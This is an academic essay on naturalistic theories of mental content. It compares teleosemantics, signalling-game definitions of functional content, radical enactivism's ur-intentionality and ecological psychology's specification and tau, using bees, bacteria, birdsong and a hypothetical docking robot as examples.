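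How precise the content is depends on what the bees do with the dance. *The language of honeybees* summarises a model, presented by J. Tautz and D. C. Sandeman in 2026, in which recruits fly in roughly the direction and for roughly the distance that the dance indicates, and then search the area for the flowers. If the model is correct, the flight can succeed as long as the flowers are within reach of the search. On Millikan's theory, the content would then be equally approximate, and a dance that brought bees to the neighbouring field would not be false.

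Millikan reports evidence that complicates the claim that the dance leads straight to action. A bee may add the location to an internal map, and if its own experience places a large body of water there, it does not fly there in response to the dance. Millikan replies that a mark on the map is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation as long as the bee uses it only to fly to the place. But a bee that ignores a dance because of the water seems to be using its map to check one piece of information against another.

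For Millikan, one state can carry both information about the world and information for an action. A critic can accept that the dance guides the flight and still ask why nectar should be part of the dance's content, and not merely something the flight needs to succeed. Her argument also concerns information *for* only in the sense of guiding action. The dance gets its function from selection, which leaves open whether what selection favoured is also one of the bee's own goals.

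### Content in signalling games

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, make the idea precise enough to calculate. They use a type of game that David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later adapted to evolution. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a message. A receiver sees only the message and chooses an act. The act and the state together determine each player's payoff. The system is at equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own rule.

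The *informational content* of a message is the list of probabilities of the states given that message, provided that the message changes at least one of those probabilities. A message has *functional content* only if a selection process (natural selection or learning) maintains the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to that message than to at least one other. Its functional content is then the state or states whose match with the receiver's response helps to keep the sender's and receiver's rules stable.

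To measure this, Shea and colleagues first find each player's baseline, the average payoff when the receiver ignores all messages and does what is best on the whole. They count only the states in which the message occurs and both players do better than their baselines. If the sender's gain over the baseline in state *i* is *g* and the receiver's is *h*, then for a receiver with a single response to message *M* the weight of that state is

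$$F_i = \frac{P(S_i \mid M)\,\min(g_i, h_i)}{\sum_j P(S_j \mid M)\,\min(g_j, h_j)}$$

where the sum covers the states that count. If the receiver mixes several responses, they analyse each one separately and average the results.

In the simplest game there are two equally likely states, and the sender and receiver benefit only when the receiver's act suits the state. If the sender uses a different message for each state and the receiver always responds correctly, each message's informational content and functional content are the same. If the receiver instead always responds wrongly, each message still makes one state certain, so its informational content is unchanged, but it has no functional content because using it benefits neither player.

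The two kinds of content differ more interestingly in a game about mating. A male is of high or low quality, and a female can mate with him or refuse. The male's payoff comes first:

| Male's quality | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Males can perform a display that costs a high-quality male ¼ and a low-quality male ½. At one equilibrium, every high-quality male displays, one in three low-quality males does too, and females accept half of the males that display and none of the others. The figures that Shea and colleagues give imply that a quarter of the males are of high quality. The probability that a displaying male is of high quality is then

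$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.5$$

A female who mates with a displaying male can therefore expect 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as she gets by refusing, so she has no reason to change her rule. A low-quality male who displays can expect 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 1, the same as he gets without displaying.

The informational content of the display is (0.5, 0.5). The display raises the probability of high quality from 0.25 to 0.5 but rules nothing out, so it would not be false in any state of the world.

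To find the display's functional content, we need each sex's baseline payoff without signals. A female who always mates averages 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and one who always refuses gets 1. Refusing is therefore the best general policy, and the baseline is 1 for both sexes. When a female mates with a displaying male of high quality, she gets 2 and he gets 1.75 after the deduction for displaying, so both exceed their baselines. When she mates with a male of low quality, she gets 0, and refusing never gives her more than 1. High quality is therefore the only state in which both can exceed their baselines, and the functional content of the display is (1, 0), or "high quality".

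On this reading, the display is false whenever it comes from a low-quality male, as half of all displays do. Shea and colleagues call it deception when the female mates with him and attempted deception when she refuses. With these figures, each happens in one in eight encounters. Biologists already describe such males as lying, and functional content can give that description a literal sense, while informational content cannot.

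The definition has some awkward consequences. Another of the games has three equally likely states but only two messages, and the players share all payoffs. One message is sent in two of the states and always leads to the same act, which pays 7 in one and 4 in the other. The baseline is also 4, so only the state that pays 7 enters the content, and the message is strictly false half the times it is sent. Yet nobody is misled against their interests, and the players do as well as two messages allow. Shea and colleagues describe the mating game as the first of their cases with false content, which is hard to reconcile with their result here. If the lower payoff were 4.1 instead of 4, the other state would enter the content with a weight of about 3%, and the message would never be false. The definition probably needs some adjustment, because it makes truth depend on such a small difference in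 payoff.

Shea and colleagues acknowledge other problems. In some games where signals are costly, both players can be stuck at an equilibrium that is worse for them than not signalling. The definition then gives the signals no functional content, even though they match the world perfectly. The method also requires the modeller to list the states before calculating anything. Someone modelling the frog could list "fly" and "no fly", or "food" and "no food", and the resulting content would be in whichever terms they had chosen. The method can show how a signal comes to be false, but it therefore does not solve Fodor's problem. Shea and colleagues suggest that what they have defined may only be a precursor of the meaning found in language and thought.

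### How little is enough

Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics implies that too many things have representations. He thinks we should attribute representations only where doing so helps explain something in a distinctively psychological way, and he sees no such benefit for plants or bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan's theory arguably makes every living thing a representational system. Marc Artiga accepts this result and accuses Burge of assuming what he needs to prove.

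Other defenders add conditions. Peter Schulte requires sensory systems with constancy mechanisms, which keep track of properties such as an object's size or colour while sensory stimulation varies. Shea's later theory requires a system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. Conditions like Schulte's would make teleosemantics less liberal, but adopting them would also mean giving up much of the original claim about simple control systems.

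### The docking robot with its functions supplied

These theories allow artefacts, as well as living things, to have states with content if they have the right functions. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* applies Millikan's idea of derived functions to a screwdriver, which acquires the function of driving a particular screw when somebody intends to use it for that. We can therefore suppose that the docking robot's circuits have whatever functions its engineer intended.

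On Millikan's theory, the receivers produce a signal and the motor circuit consumes it. The circuit's function is to bring the robot to the dock, and turning left achieves this when the dock is on the left. A stronger left reading therefore has both a descriptive content, "dock on the left", and a directive content, "turn left". When the heater is on the left and the dock is elsewhere, the description is false, even though the robot carries out the instruction. It would then be literally correct to say, as we naturally would, that the robot mistook the heater for the dock.

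Neander's approach, applied by analogy, gives a different result. The receivers are sensitive to infrared but not to the difference between a dock and a heater, so their signal represents a strong infrared source on the left. There is one, so the signal is true. The engineer has built an accurate detector that is badly suited to a room with heaters. The two theories would disagree less if the engineer made the beacon flicker in a fixed pattern and added a filter that ignored steady infrared. The robot would then be sensitive to something that distinguishes the dock, and if a faulty filter let it home in on a heater, both theories would count the signal as false.

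A designer can also specify that the sensor is supposed to indicate the dock rather than the infrared, whereas natural selection could not settle the equivalent question for Dretske's bacteria. However, the robot then derives its content from the designer. It has no functional content in the sense of Shea and colleagues, because no selection process has stabilised its signals. Shea's later theory allows design functions as well as functions that arise from selection, learning or survival, but it is debatable whether a robot that responds only to infrared handles a wide enough range of inputs to qualify.

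Functions supplied in this way can give the robot's signals content about the dock without giving the robot a goal of its own. If someone later buys the robot to find heaters left on overnight, the new owner's intentions can give the same reading a further content, "heater on the left". The run that was an error for the engineer would then be a success, although nothing inside the robot had changed.

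## Radical enactivism: directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed radical enactivism, and Hutto and Glenda Satne proposed its account of where content comes from. Radical enactivists agree with defenders of teleosemantics that natural selection explains why a bacterium swims down into the sediment or a bee flies to a certain field. They also agree that such behaviour is directed at things in the world and can go wrong. But they deny that anything in the bacterium or the bee represents the world as being a certain way. They call this basic kind of directedness ur-intentionality. It has targets but no content, so a creature with only ur-intentionality can miss a target without misrepresenting it.

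### The hard problem of content

A naturalistic theory of content may appeal only to things that science already recognises. Covariation, like that between a tree's rings and its age, meets this requirement, but Hutto and Myin argue in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that it does not amount to content. In a dry year some trees grow an extra ring, which foresters call a false ring, but only someone who counts the rings and draws a conclusion can be mistaken about the tree's age.

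Hutto and Myin think the same holds for a state inside an animal that covaries with something outside it. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024), a paper from the University of Granada, describes the two options this leaves naturalists. They can keep covariation and give up the claim that it carries any content, or they can insist that some states really have content, in which case they have to explain where it comes from. Hutto and Myin call the task of explaining this the hard problem of content. They have to solve it too, because they accept that people have beliefs that are true or false.

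Radical enactivists take their examples of content from language and set a high standard for it. The Granada paper lists truth conditions, reference and inferential relations among their requirements. In *Being clear on content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) requires only some condition of correctness, which a map could meet without stating anything. The argument about tree rings succeeds on either standard, because covariation alone doesn't make anything correct or incorrect. Dretske and Millikan would agree, which is why they added functions, so the dispute is over whether functions are enough for content.

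### From teleosemantics to teleosemiotics

Hutto and Myin regard teleosemantics as the best naturalistic theory of content available. They think it fails to explain content, but becomes a good theory of ur-intentionality once its claims about content are removed.

Radical enactivists' main objection to content is that it explains nothing. If we know that an animal is sensitive to some feature of its surroundings, and that selection favoured this sensitivity because of what the feature usually accompanied, we can explain what the animal does and why it usually succeeds. Saying that the animal represents the feature accurately, they argue, adds nothing to this explanation. They also object that content fixed by history has no causal power in the present. It may help to explain why an animal has a certain mechanism, but not how the mechanism works. Finally, they hold that functions supply a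 standard of success but not of truth, which is the most disputed step in their argument.

Radical enactivists keep teleosemantics only as an account of what responses target. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Selection favoured the pecking because earlier chicks that pecked at such bills got fed. We can describe the bill as a red-spotted object or as a source of food, but it is the same object either way. In a passage that the Granada paper quotes, Hutto and Satne say that biology can tell us what ancestral devices targeted only "extensionally speaking", meaning that it identifies the things themselves and not a way of describing them. Beliefs do depend on the description, since a person can believe that the bill has a red spot without believing that it is a source of food. On Hutto and Satne's view, the chick is directed at the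 bill but not at the bill *as* food or *as* something red.

Hutto calls this theory teleosemiotics. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, explain the two halves of the word. The "semiotics" is sensitivity to natural signs, which are things that covary with other things, as smoke does with fire. Covariation is symmetric, so it cannot explain why the chick is directed at the bill and not the bill at the chick. The "teleo" half supplies the direction, because the chick uses its sensitivity in behaviour that selection has shaped. In a 2008 book, Hutto attributes the resulting directedness to the whole organism, not to its inner states or to the signs. Here too he differs from Millikan, for whom the signal itself has content.

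Other philosophers had already separated directedness from content, as Hutto and Myin acknowledge. In a 2012 paper on animal minds, Carl Sachs argued that only special, non-basic kinds of cognition call for a distinction between what a thought refers to and how the thought presents it. H. D. Muller called in 2014 for a more nuanced understanding of intentionality.

### Where content is supposed to come from

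Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, propose that philosophers stop looking for a natural relation identical to content and instead explain how content arose. In 1990 John Haugeland had sorted theories of intentionality into three camps, and Hutto and Satne assign each camp a task. Theories based on natural selection would explain ur-intentionality, theories such as Daniel Dennett's would explain what people do when they ascribe beliefs to one another, and theories based on social norms would explain how creatures with only ur-intentionality came to take part in practices that involve content.

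An account of this kind looks circular if we accept three claims together:

1. Mastering a social practice requires cognition.
2. Cognition requires intentionality.
3. Intentionality requires content.

Social practices would then presuppose the content they are meant to explain. Ur-intentionality removes this circle by making the third claim false. Creatures without content can respond to one another, imitate one another and develop shared habits, and content can arise from there.

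Hutto and Myin think that content involves a kind of standard that requires language, or something like it. They quote Huw Price, who says that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". Someone who says that a tree is ninety years old can be wrong even if the statement is useful and everybody accepts it.

That standard is also the hardest part of the programme to explain. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) raise a problem from Haugeland. Pressure to conform can explain how a group comes to have rules, and why a member's behaviour counts as proper or improper under them. But a whole group can easily be wrong about the world, whereas it makes little sense to say that most of a group is wrong about what its own rules require. Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet between Mercury and the Sun, and he would still have been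 wrong if every astronomer had agreed with him. An account that begins with conformity therefore still has to explain how the facts, and not only agreement with the group, came to determine whether people are right.

Other critics argue that if the hard problem defeats every theory based on covariation and function, it should also defeat a theory based on social practices. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is insoluble only if one uses too few resources to solve it. They draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology and social neuroscience, without requiring that any of these reduce to biology or physics. The reply is fair, since a different starting point may lead to a different result. However, they describe the philosophical part of the work as clarifying the issues and sketching plausible explanations. A sketch can show that a social origin for content is not circular,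 but it does not yet show that content arose this way.

Critics have also objected that radical enactivism leaves an evolutionary gap between minds without content and minds with it. Hutto and Myin answer that the evolutionary story has "kinks" but no breaks. *Keeping cognition kinky* defends this answer against Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, maintaining that contentful thought needs a special explanation and did not simply grow out of what came before. Sachs, commenting on Hutto and Myin's summary of their book, worried about a gap within a single person. Mark Lance had criticised a similar view of Sachs's own by comparing it to chessboxing, a sport in which players alternate between rounds of chess and boxing. Someone who sees a ripe apple and judges it ripe does not seem to alternate between a skill without content and a skill with it, and Sachs thought radical enactivism might face the same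 difficulty.

### Can there be a target without a description?

The Granada paper reports an objection from Mark Rowlands, who denies that anything can be directed at an object plain and simple. A frog's visual mechanism has the same relation to a fly, to a temporal stage of the fly, and to the fly's undetached parts. Rowlands concludes that we cannot say what the frog is directed at until we know how the object appears to it. This way of appearing, called a mode of presentation, looks very much like content.

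Hutto and Myin allow that things can look or feel a certain way to an animal but deny that this implies representation. That answers part of the objection, though it is less helpful for a bacterium, to which things may not look or feel any way. They could also say that Rowlands's alternatives make no difference, because an animal that catches a fly also catches a stage of the fly and all of its parts, so the catch succeeds under every description.

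Cases are harder when the descriptions pick out different things. When a bar magnet leads Dretske's bacteria upwards, they have missed their target if the target is oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is the direction of the local magnetic field. It doesn't help to count whatever now sets off the response as the target, because nothing could then miss, and the disjunction problem would return in a new form. Hutto and Myin say that the concerns about teleosemantics "vanish entirely" once we speak of targets instead of contents. This is true of Rowlands's flies but not of the bacteria, because whether the bacteria have missed depends on which description gives their target.

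### Is directedness too weak to explain behaviour?

O'Brien and Opie, in *Behaviourism Redux*, accept that there must be a weaker kind of intentionality than that of beliefs, but think ur-intentionality is too weak. They see it as a return to behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their histories of stimulus and response. They argue that the stimuli at any moment are too poor to account for the variety and precision of behaviour, so animals must have inner states that represent their surroundings. They add that natural selection gives the wrong sort of explanation, because it can explain why there are animals that avoid predators cleverly, but not how an individual animal does it.

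Hutto and Myin answer that the charge depends on there being only two options, an intellect that represents the world and a mechanism that merely reacts. Drawing on Fermín Fulda's work on bacteria, they claim that living, adaptive agents can fall between the two and engage actively with their surroundings. This places their theory between the two options but doesn't explain how such agents engage with their surroundings. A better answer is that teleosemiotics allows appeal to an animal's inner structure. The history explains why the animal has its brain, and neuroscience can explain how the brain works. Radical enactivists deny only that the states neuroscience describes have content.

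O'Brien and Opie themselves propose that inner states represent things by resembling them, as the bright and dark areas of an X-ray image resemble variations in bone density. Hutto and Myin reply that structural similarities, like covariations, are common in nature and come with no standard of correctness. The resemblance between the X-ray image and the bone holds equally in both directions.

#### The birdsong exchange

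Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, argued for representation in the comments on Hutto and Myin's summary. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. Its first attempts are poor, like a baby's babbling. It listens to itself, and its song slowly comes to match the adult's, whereas a deafened bird never produces the right song. Thomson argues that the bird's brain must store the adult's song and compute the difference between it and the bird's own. Neurons in a region called HVC, which is important for this learning, respond to a recording of the adult's song while the bird is silent. He thinks it natural to call what the brain has stored a representation whose content is the song.

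Myin replied that listening changes the structure of the bird's brain in ways that affect its later learning. He thought the explanation requires a correspondence between the brain and the song, but no stored message. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk. Thomson answered that systematic covariation *is* information. He agreed that it isn't enough for representation, since otherwise a tree's shadow would represent the time of day. But he held that a structure that also has a function and guides behaviour is a representation, as a street map is.

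Both sides accept that the brain changes and comes to correspond to the song, so part of their disagreement is about the word "information". The error signal does not settle the rest, because when the bird's singing differs from the stored pattern, the singing has to change. In this respect the pattern works like Anscombe's shopping list rather than an inventory.

Suppose instead that a bird stored a distorted version of the adult's song and learned to match it perfectly. Its error signal would fall to zero while it sang the wrong song. Thomson could say that the bird's memory of the adult was inaccurate, and Myin could say that its learning had failed to do what such learning evolved to do. Both would predict the same behaviour. Thomson locates the fault in the stored pattern, which is useful to a neuroscientist, but Myin can do the same by saying that the pattern fails to correspond to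 the song.

#### A level in between

Coelho Mollo agrees with Hutto and Satne that the bacteria represent nothing. In his view they have evolved to respond to magnetic fields, and talk of content does not help explain this. But he objects that the choice between ur-intentionality and the content of beliefs leaves out most of what cognitive science studies. His examples include cells in the visual cortex that detect edges and the spatial maps in a rat's hippocampus. Both seem to have correctness conditions, although rats don't depend on social practices for them. If content requires such practices, infants and solitary animals have no states with content.

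He concedes that a thoroughgoing radical enactivist can reject the examples by denying that perception and navigation involve representation at all. The enactivist would then have to explain perception, memory and planning without representation, in as much detail as rival accounts do. Coelho Mollo judged in 2015 that nobody had done so.

### Skill and learning

Kiverstein and Rietveld also aim to describe intentionality without mental content, but think that Hutto and Satne begin in the wrong place. They read ur-intentionality as a set of "targeted response tendencies", each ready to respond to the right trigger. The tick fits this description well. It hangs from a branch until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops, runs about in the fur until it finds warmth, and burrows.

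A rabbit fits less well, because when it hears a rustle while eating a carrot, a nearby hole immediately matters more to it than the carrot, though the carrot still matters a little. Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that an animal can switch like this because it is ready for several actions at once, and that its needs determine how strongly each one attracts it. They call this skilled intentionality, a selective responsiveness to affordances (the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer). A skilled animal can also sense when it is doing badly and improve. A weaver bird, for example, adjusts its handling of the grass when the nest is not holding together.

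They admit that their view is compatible with ur-intentionality and that Hutto and Satne say little about what response tendencies are. Their objection therefore shows that the theory is incomplete for rabbits, not that it is false. It is also unclear that skill comes first. They first present the tick as a simple case of responsiveness to what matters in its way of life, but later say it may have only fixed triggers. If fixed triggers are enough for the tick to have directedness, the most basic directedness does not need skill.

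The Granada paper argues that radical enactivism also needs to explain how an individual develops directedness. Evolution may equip an animal with the mechanisms for directedness, but the individual still has to develop the ability to use them. For example, a child with a normal brain who grows up without company does not learn to speak. The paper accepts ur-intentionality and offers a theory of perceptual learning from ecological psychology to explain how an individual acquires it.

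Radical enactivists do give some account of learning. In a passage that the Granada paper quotes, they say that an organism's tendencies adjust as it moves towards an "optimal grip" on situations, a phrase that Kiverstein and Rietveld also use. These adjustments set new norms through "selection by consequences" within a single life, so an animal's targets need not all come from its ancestors. The passage does not describe how this process works in any particular animal, so the request for more detail is reasonable.

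### Directedness in the eye of the observer

Hutto argued that people who credit animals with beliefs read human abilities into them. Abramova and Villalobos turn this argument against ur-intentionality. In their view, observers project even directedness without content onto living things.

They begin by pointing out that nonliving things also interact selectively. Water mixes with wine and not with oil, but nobody thinks that water is directed at wine. An iron bowl reacts selectively with air and moisture, and it remains a bowl while it rusts. Adding the requirement that a system keep itself going by its own activity still lets in candle flames and stars. Anyone who bases intentionality on selective interaction must therefore either accept that flames have it or explain why only living things do.

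Next they use the work of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby to build up the appearance of purpose in steps. A pendulum returns to the centre whichever way one pushes it, and Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said it seeks the centre. Thermostats add negative feedback. A greenhouse regulates several conditions at once. Ashby's Homeostat, an electromagnetic machine, has a second layer of feedback that acts through the first. An animal has many such layered, interacting loops, and unlike a thermostat it disintegrates if its supply of matter and energy stops. When a thirsty animal gets up and drinks, a very complex stable system is returning to its steady state. An observer naturally sees a purpose in this, much as people on Earth naturally see the Sun going round them.

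Following the biologist Humberto Maturana, they argue that the apparent direction from the animal outwards is also relative to the observer. Sensation changes movement, and movement changes sensation through the surroundings, forming a closed loop. An observer in the gap between two neurons could equally treat that gap as the "world" at which the rest of the loop is directed.

The projection view works well against theories that find intentionality wherever a system is selective or stable. It has less force against a theory based on selection history, which can exclude pendulums because their return to the centre was not selected for in earlier pendulums. Abramova and Villalobos can answer that a system's present structure determines everything it does, so its ancestry adds nothing. But a heart's present structure also determines everything it does, and defenders of selected effects still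 say that the heart has the function of pumping. To sustain the objection, Abramova and Villalobos would therefore need a general argument against historical functions.

The comparison with the Sun is also doubtful. Astronomers had evidence that the Earth moves, which contradicts the appearance that the Sun moves around it. An explanation of how an animal stays stable does not contradict the claim that the animal is directed at water, and may describe what that directedness consists of.

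We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance when we interpret and predict what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He holds that all intentionality is ascribed in this way, but that the ascriptions work because they track real patterns in behaviour. Slors (2015) points out in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* that ur-intentionality, by contrast, would exist even if nobody ascribed it.

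Slors argues that Dennett could still accept ur-intentionality. Dennett says that many animals can tell the movement of another animal from the rustling of leaves, and what they detect is there whether or not they detect it. Accepting ur-intentionality would also help him answer critics who complain that his theory makes beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. He could say that we ascribe beliefs to creatures that are already directed at things. If Abramova and Villalobos are right, this defence fails, because the directedness would also be something we ascribe.

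We can predict most of what the docking robot does by supposing that it wants a charge and believes that the dock is on the left. This works equally well however the robot came to exist, but whether the robot has ur-intentionality depends on its history.

### Artefacts with a selection history

Kiverstein and Rietveld remark that even thermostats and missile guidance systems have targeted response tendencies. This does not show that such machines have ur-intentionality, because Hutto and Satne say they mean tendencies that owe their targets to an animal's evolutionary history. A thermostat has no such history, and neither does the docking robot, since the engineer built only one. On this theory, nothing in the robot is directed at the dock, even though its signals guide it there.

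A robot whose control program evolved is a harder case. Suppose the engineer generates several hundred random control programs, keeps those that reach the dock most often, copies them with small changes and repeats the process for a thousand generations. The resulting program turns the robot towards strong infrared because earlier programs that did so reached the dock.

Radical enactivists discuss directedness in terms of living things. Hutto and Satne appeal to selective pressures on ancestral organisms, Hutto speaks of an attitude of the whole organism, and the reply to the charge of behaviourism concerns living agents. These statements fit the cases the theory was designed to explain, but they are not arguments that a machine could not have directedness.

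Their premises seem to allow more. On this theory, a creature has a target because of what earlier responses of the same kind were directed at and how those responses succeeded. The engineer's program has such a history. If learning within one life can also set norms, the selection does not have to act on whole organisms over generations. By this reasoning, the program has docks as its target, and it misses that target when it drives the robot to an electric heater.

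A radical enactivist could reply that only biological selection counts, or that only a living thing can be directed at anything. Hutto moved towards the second answer in *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life* (2011), which gives reasons for siding with Evan Thompson, who explains a bacterium's directedness at sugar by its need for sugar to stay alive. This answer excludes the machine because it is not alive, whatever its history of selection, and the radical enactivist would need to defend that requirement separately.

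On this view, the program has no content even if it has a target. Its run to the heater would then be a failure, but not a mistake about where the dock is. To make such a mistake, the robot would have to take part in practices in which it could answer for the truth of what it said.

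## Ecological psychology: information for possible actions

Ecological psychologists study how animals use what they perceive to control what they do. James Gibson, who founded the approach, held that an animal can perceive its surroundings without representing them, because the light, sound and pressure that reach it are rich enough to guide its actions. This makes ecological psychologists obvious allies for radical enactivists. But they also speak of "information about the environment", and radical enactivists suspect that such talk reintroduces content.

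The explicit contrast between "information for" and "information about" comes from *Information without content* (van Dijk, Withagen and Bongers 2015), a reply to that suspicion. They read Gibson's later work as treating information as *for* affordances (possibilities for action), not *about* them. They think ecological psychologists after Gibson slipped back into the vocabulary of the cognitive psychology he opposed. They propose dropping "about" altogether and hold that information exists "only in use".

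### Affordances and structured light

A mug affords grasping to someone with opposable thumbs and a hand of the right size, but not to a dog. According to *Affordances* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a typical situation offers thousands of affordances, most of which people don't notice, such as crawling under a chair. Ecological psychologists therefore distinguish affordances from invitations, which are the few possible actions that are relevant to somebody at the time.

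To explain how an animal perceives affordances, Gibson distinguished stimulation from information. Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja, in *Ecological Psychology Is Radical Enough*, retell his example of a lit room that fills with dense fog. Light still stimulates the eye, but it no longer arrives in a pattern that depends on the walls and furniture, so it carries no information about them. Gibson called the patterned light that surrounds an observer the ambient optic array.

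Some patterns exist only while the observer moves. When someone walks past a row of trees, the near ones shift across the view faster than the far ones, and the difference in speed reveals their distances. Touch also depends on movement in experiments where people judge the length of an unseen rod by wielding it. They need to feel the rod's resistance to turning, which they can do only by turning it. Doubling the length of a uniform rod makes it eight times as hard to turn from one end, so among rods of the same wood and thickness, each length has a different resistance.

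Ecological psychologists call such a lawful one-to-one relation *specification*. If each pattern corresponds to one state of the surroundings, and each perception to one pattern, then each perception corresponds to one state of the surroundings. An animal that detects the pattern has no ambiguity to resolve, so its brain doesn't have to build a picture of the world from poor evidence. This is what they mean by calling perception direct.

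The relation is lawful only within limits. If a steel rod is added to the wooden ones, resistance no longer matches length. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues accept William Warren's definition, on which ecological laws need only be "regular within an ecological context or constraint".

### Braking on tau

The best-known example of specification is a ratio called tau. An object of width *S* at distance *d* takes up an angle *θ* in the view, which for small angles is about *S/d* radians. If the gap closes at speed *v*, the angle grows at about *Sv/d²* radians a second. Tau is the angle divided by its rate of growth:

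$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot{\theta}} \approx \frac{S/d}{Sv/d^{2}} = \frac{d}{v}$$

The width cancels out, leaving *d/v*, the time until contact if the speed stays the same. An object that takes up 0.1 radians and grows at 0.05 radians a second will arrive in 2 seconds. These values fit both a car 2 metres wide, 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres a second, and a 20-centimetre ball 2 metres away and closing at 1 metre a second, so tau alone does not distinguish them.

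A controller can use tau to stop without working out distance, speed or size. To stop exactly at an obstacle with steady braking, a vehicle needs a deceleration of *v²/2d*. Under that deceleration, tau falls by half a second every second:

$$\dot{\tau} = -1 + \frac{d}{v^{2}}\cdot\frac{v^{2}}{2d} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The controller therefore measures tau repeatedly, braking harder if tau is falling faster than this and easing off if it is falling more slowly. It needs only the angle and a clock to do so. For example, a car 20 metres from a wall is travelling at 10 metres a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. After one second it is 11.25 metres away at 7.5 metres a second, and tau has fallen from 2 seconds to 1.5. After two seconds it is 5 metres away at 5 metres a second, and tau is 1 second.

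Segundo-Ortin and colleagues also claim that detecting tau is enough to perceive which actions are possible. In their example, a dog jumps into the road in front of a car. For a time the driver can still stop by braking, and after that the only option is to steer. But the deceleration needed to stop is *v/2τ*, which depends on speed as well as tau. At a tau of 2 seconds, a car doing 10 metres a second needs 2.5 metres per second squared, while one doing 40 needs 10. If the brakes can manage only 8, only the first driver can stop in time, although tau is the same for both. Tau by itself therefore specifies a time and not an affordance, though other patterns in the light, such as how fast the road streams past, may supply the missing information.

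Tau also specifies the time to contact only under a constraint, namely that the speed of approach is constant. Much of the early evidence on tau came from work by David Lee and colleagues on gannets, seabirds that plunge into the water after fish. A gannet speeds up as it falls. If it is 10 metres above the water and falling at 10 metres a second, tau is 1 second, but (ignoring air resistance) the bird hits the water after about 0.74 seconds. At 20 metres and 20 metres a second, tau is again 1 second, but the real time is about 0.83 seconds. A gannet can still use tau to time its entry if it allows a margin. But since the same tau can correspond to different times for a falling bird, "lawful" must mean something closer to "reliable enough for this task".

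### Learning which pattern to use

James and Eleanor Gibson held that people learn to perceive by coming to attend to better patterns in the same surroundings, not by adding stored knowledge to poor stimuli, as many theories claim. They called this process the education of attention. Jacobs and Michaels developed this idea into the theory of direct learning. They describe the patterns that could guide a task as points in a space, and learning as a path through that space from less specific patterns towards more specific ones.

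Timing a hit shows what such a path could look like. Suppose that balls 20 centimetres wide roll towards a player at a steady 4 metres a second, and that the player must begin to swing half a second before they arrive. The player could swing when the ball's image grows at 0.2 radians a second, which happens when the ball is 2 metres away. This works for balls of that size, but the image of a ball half as wide does not grow that fast until the ball is 1.41 metres away, so the player swings about 0.15 seconds late. A player who waits for tau to reach half a second is on time with both balls. An experimenter who varies the size of the ball can therefore tell from the errors which pattern a player is using, and the errors also give the player a reason to switch to tau.

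*The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* cites experiments on balancing poles, punching or avoiding falling balls, and intercepting objects that move sideways. It reports that novices rely on less specific patterns and experts on the most specific one. The paper concludes that learning to pick up the most specific pattern is how an individual comes to have a target at all.

The results don't support that conclusion. The player in the example was trying to hit the ball from the start, and the theory begins with an organism that has a goal. Direct learning can explain how a player gets better at hitting a target, but it assumes that the ball is the target.

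### Does specification bring in content?

Erik Myin argued in 2016 that ecological psychologists had moved content from the head into the world instead of getting rid of it. If a pattern in the light "specifies" an affordance, in the sense of describing it, then perception starts from something that already has meaning. Ecological psychology would then face the hard problem of content, like any other theory that relies on content. Myin appeals instead to the organism's history. An animal that has stood on branches that bear its weight can become sensitive to how such branches look, even though nothing in the light specifies that they will hold it.

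Segundo-Ortin and colleagues reply that Myin has misread the word "specifies". They say it means only that tau and time to contact covary lawfully, and covariation is the one kind of information that radical enactivists already accept. They quote Gibson, who wrote in 1966 that "information about something means only specificity to something". He also wrote that light and sound, unlike people, cannot lie. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues add that ecological psychologists call information meaningful in the sense that it offers an organism possible actions, and that this sense does not involve truth.

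They are right about the meaning of "specification". It is symmetrical, like other covariation, and nobody thinks that the time to contact describes tau. But this defence applies only to the light. Suppose that a balloon inflates in front of a vehicle while keeping its distance. The image grows, tau reaches 2 seconds and the vehicle brakes, although nothing is about to hit it. There is no error in the light, but a defender of teleosemantics would look for one in the state of the braking system, which responds as it would to an approaching obstacle. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues allow for this when they say that ecological psychology does not imply a representational reading but is logically compatible with one.

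Some ecological psychologists welcome content. Andrew Wilson, in *Is the Ecological Approach Radical Enough?* (2016), objects that van Dijk and colleagues treat affordances as relations between animal and environment. He thinks affordances must be dispositions, which are properties of things, because light can bounce off a surface but not off a relation. A pattern that such a property causes can then be about that property. He holds that specification differs in kind from reliable covariation and can support meaning, which covariation cannot. A reader asked in the comments how specification differs from covariation that is 100% reliable, apart from being unique to its source. This is a good question, because uniqueness rules out ambiguity but doesn't make it possible for the pattern to be wrong.

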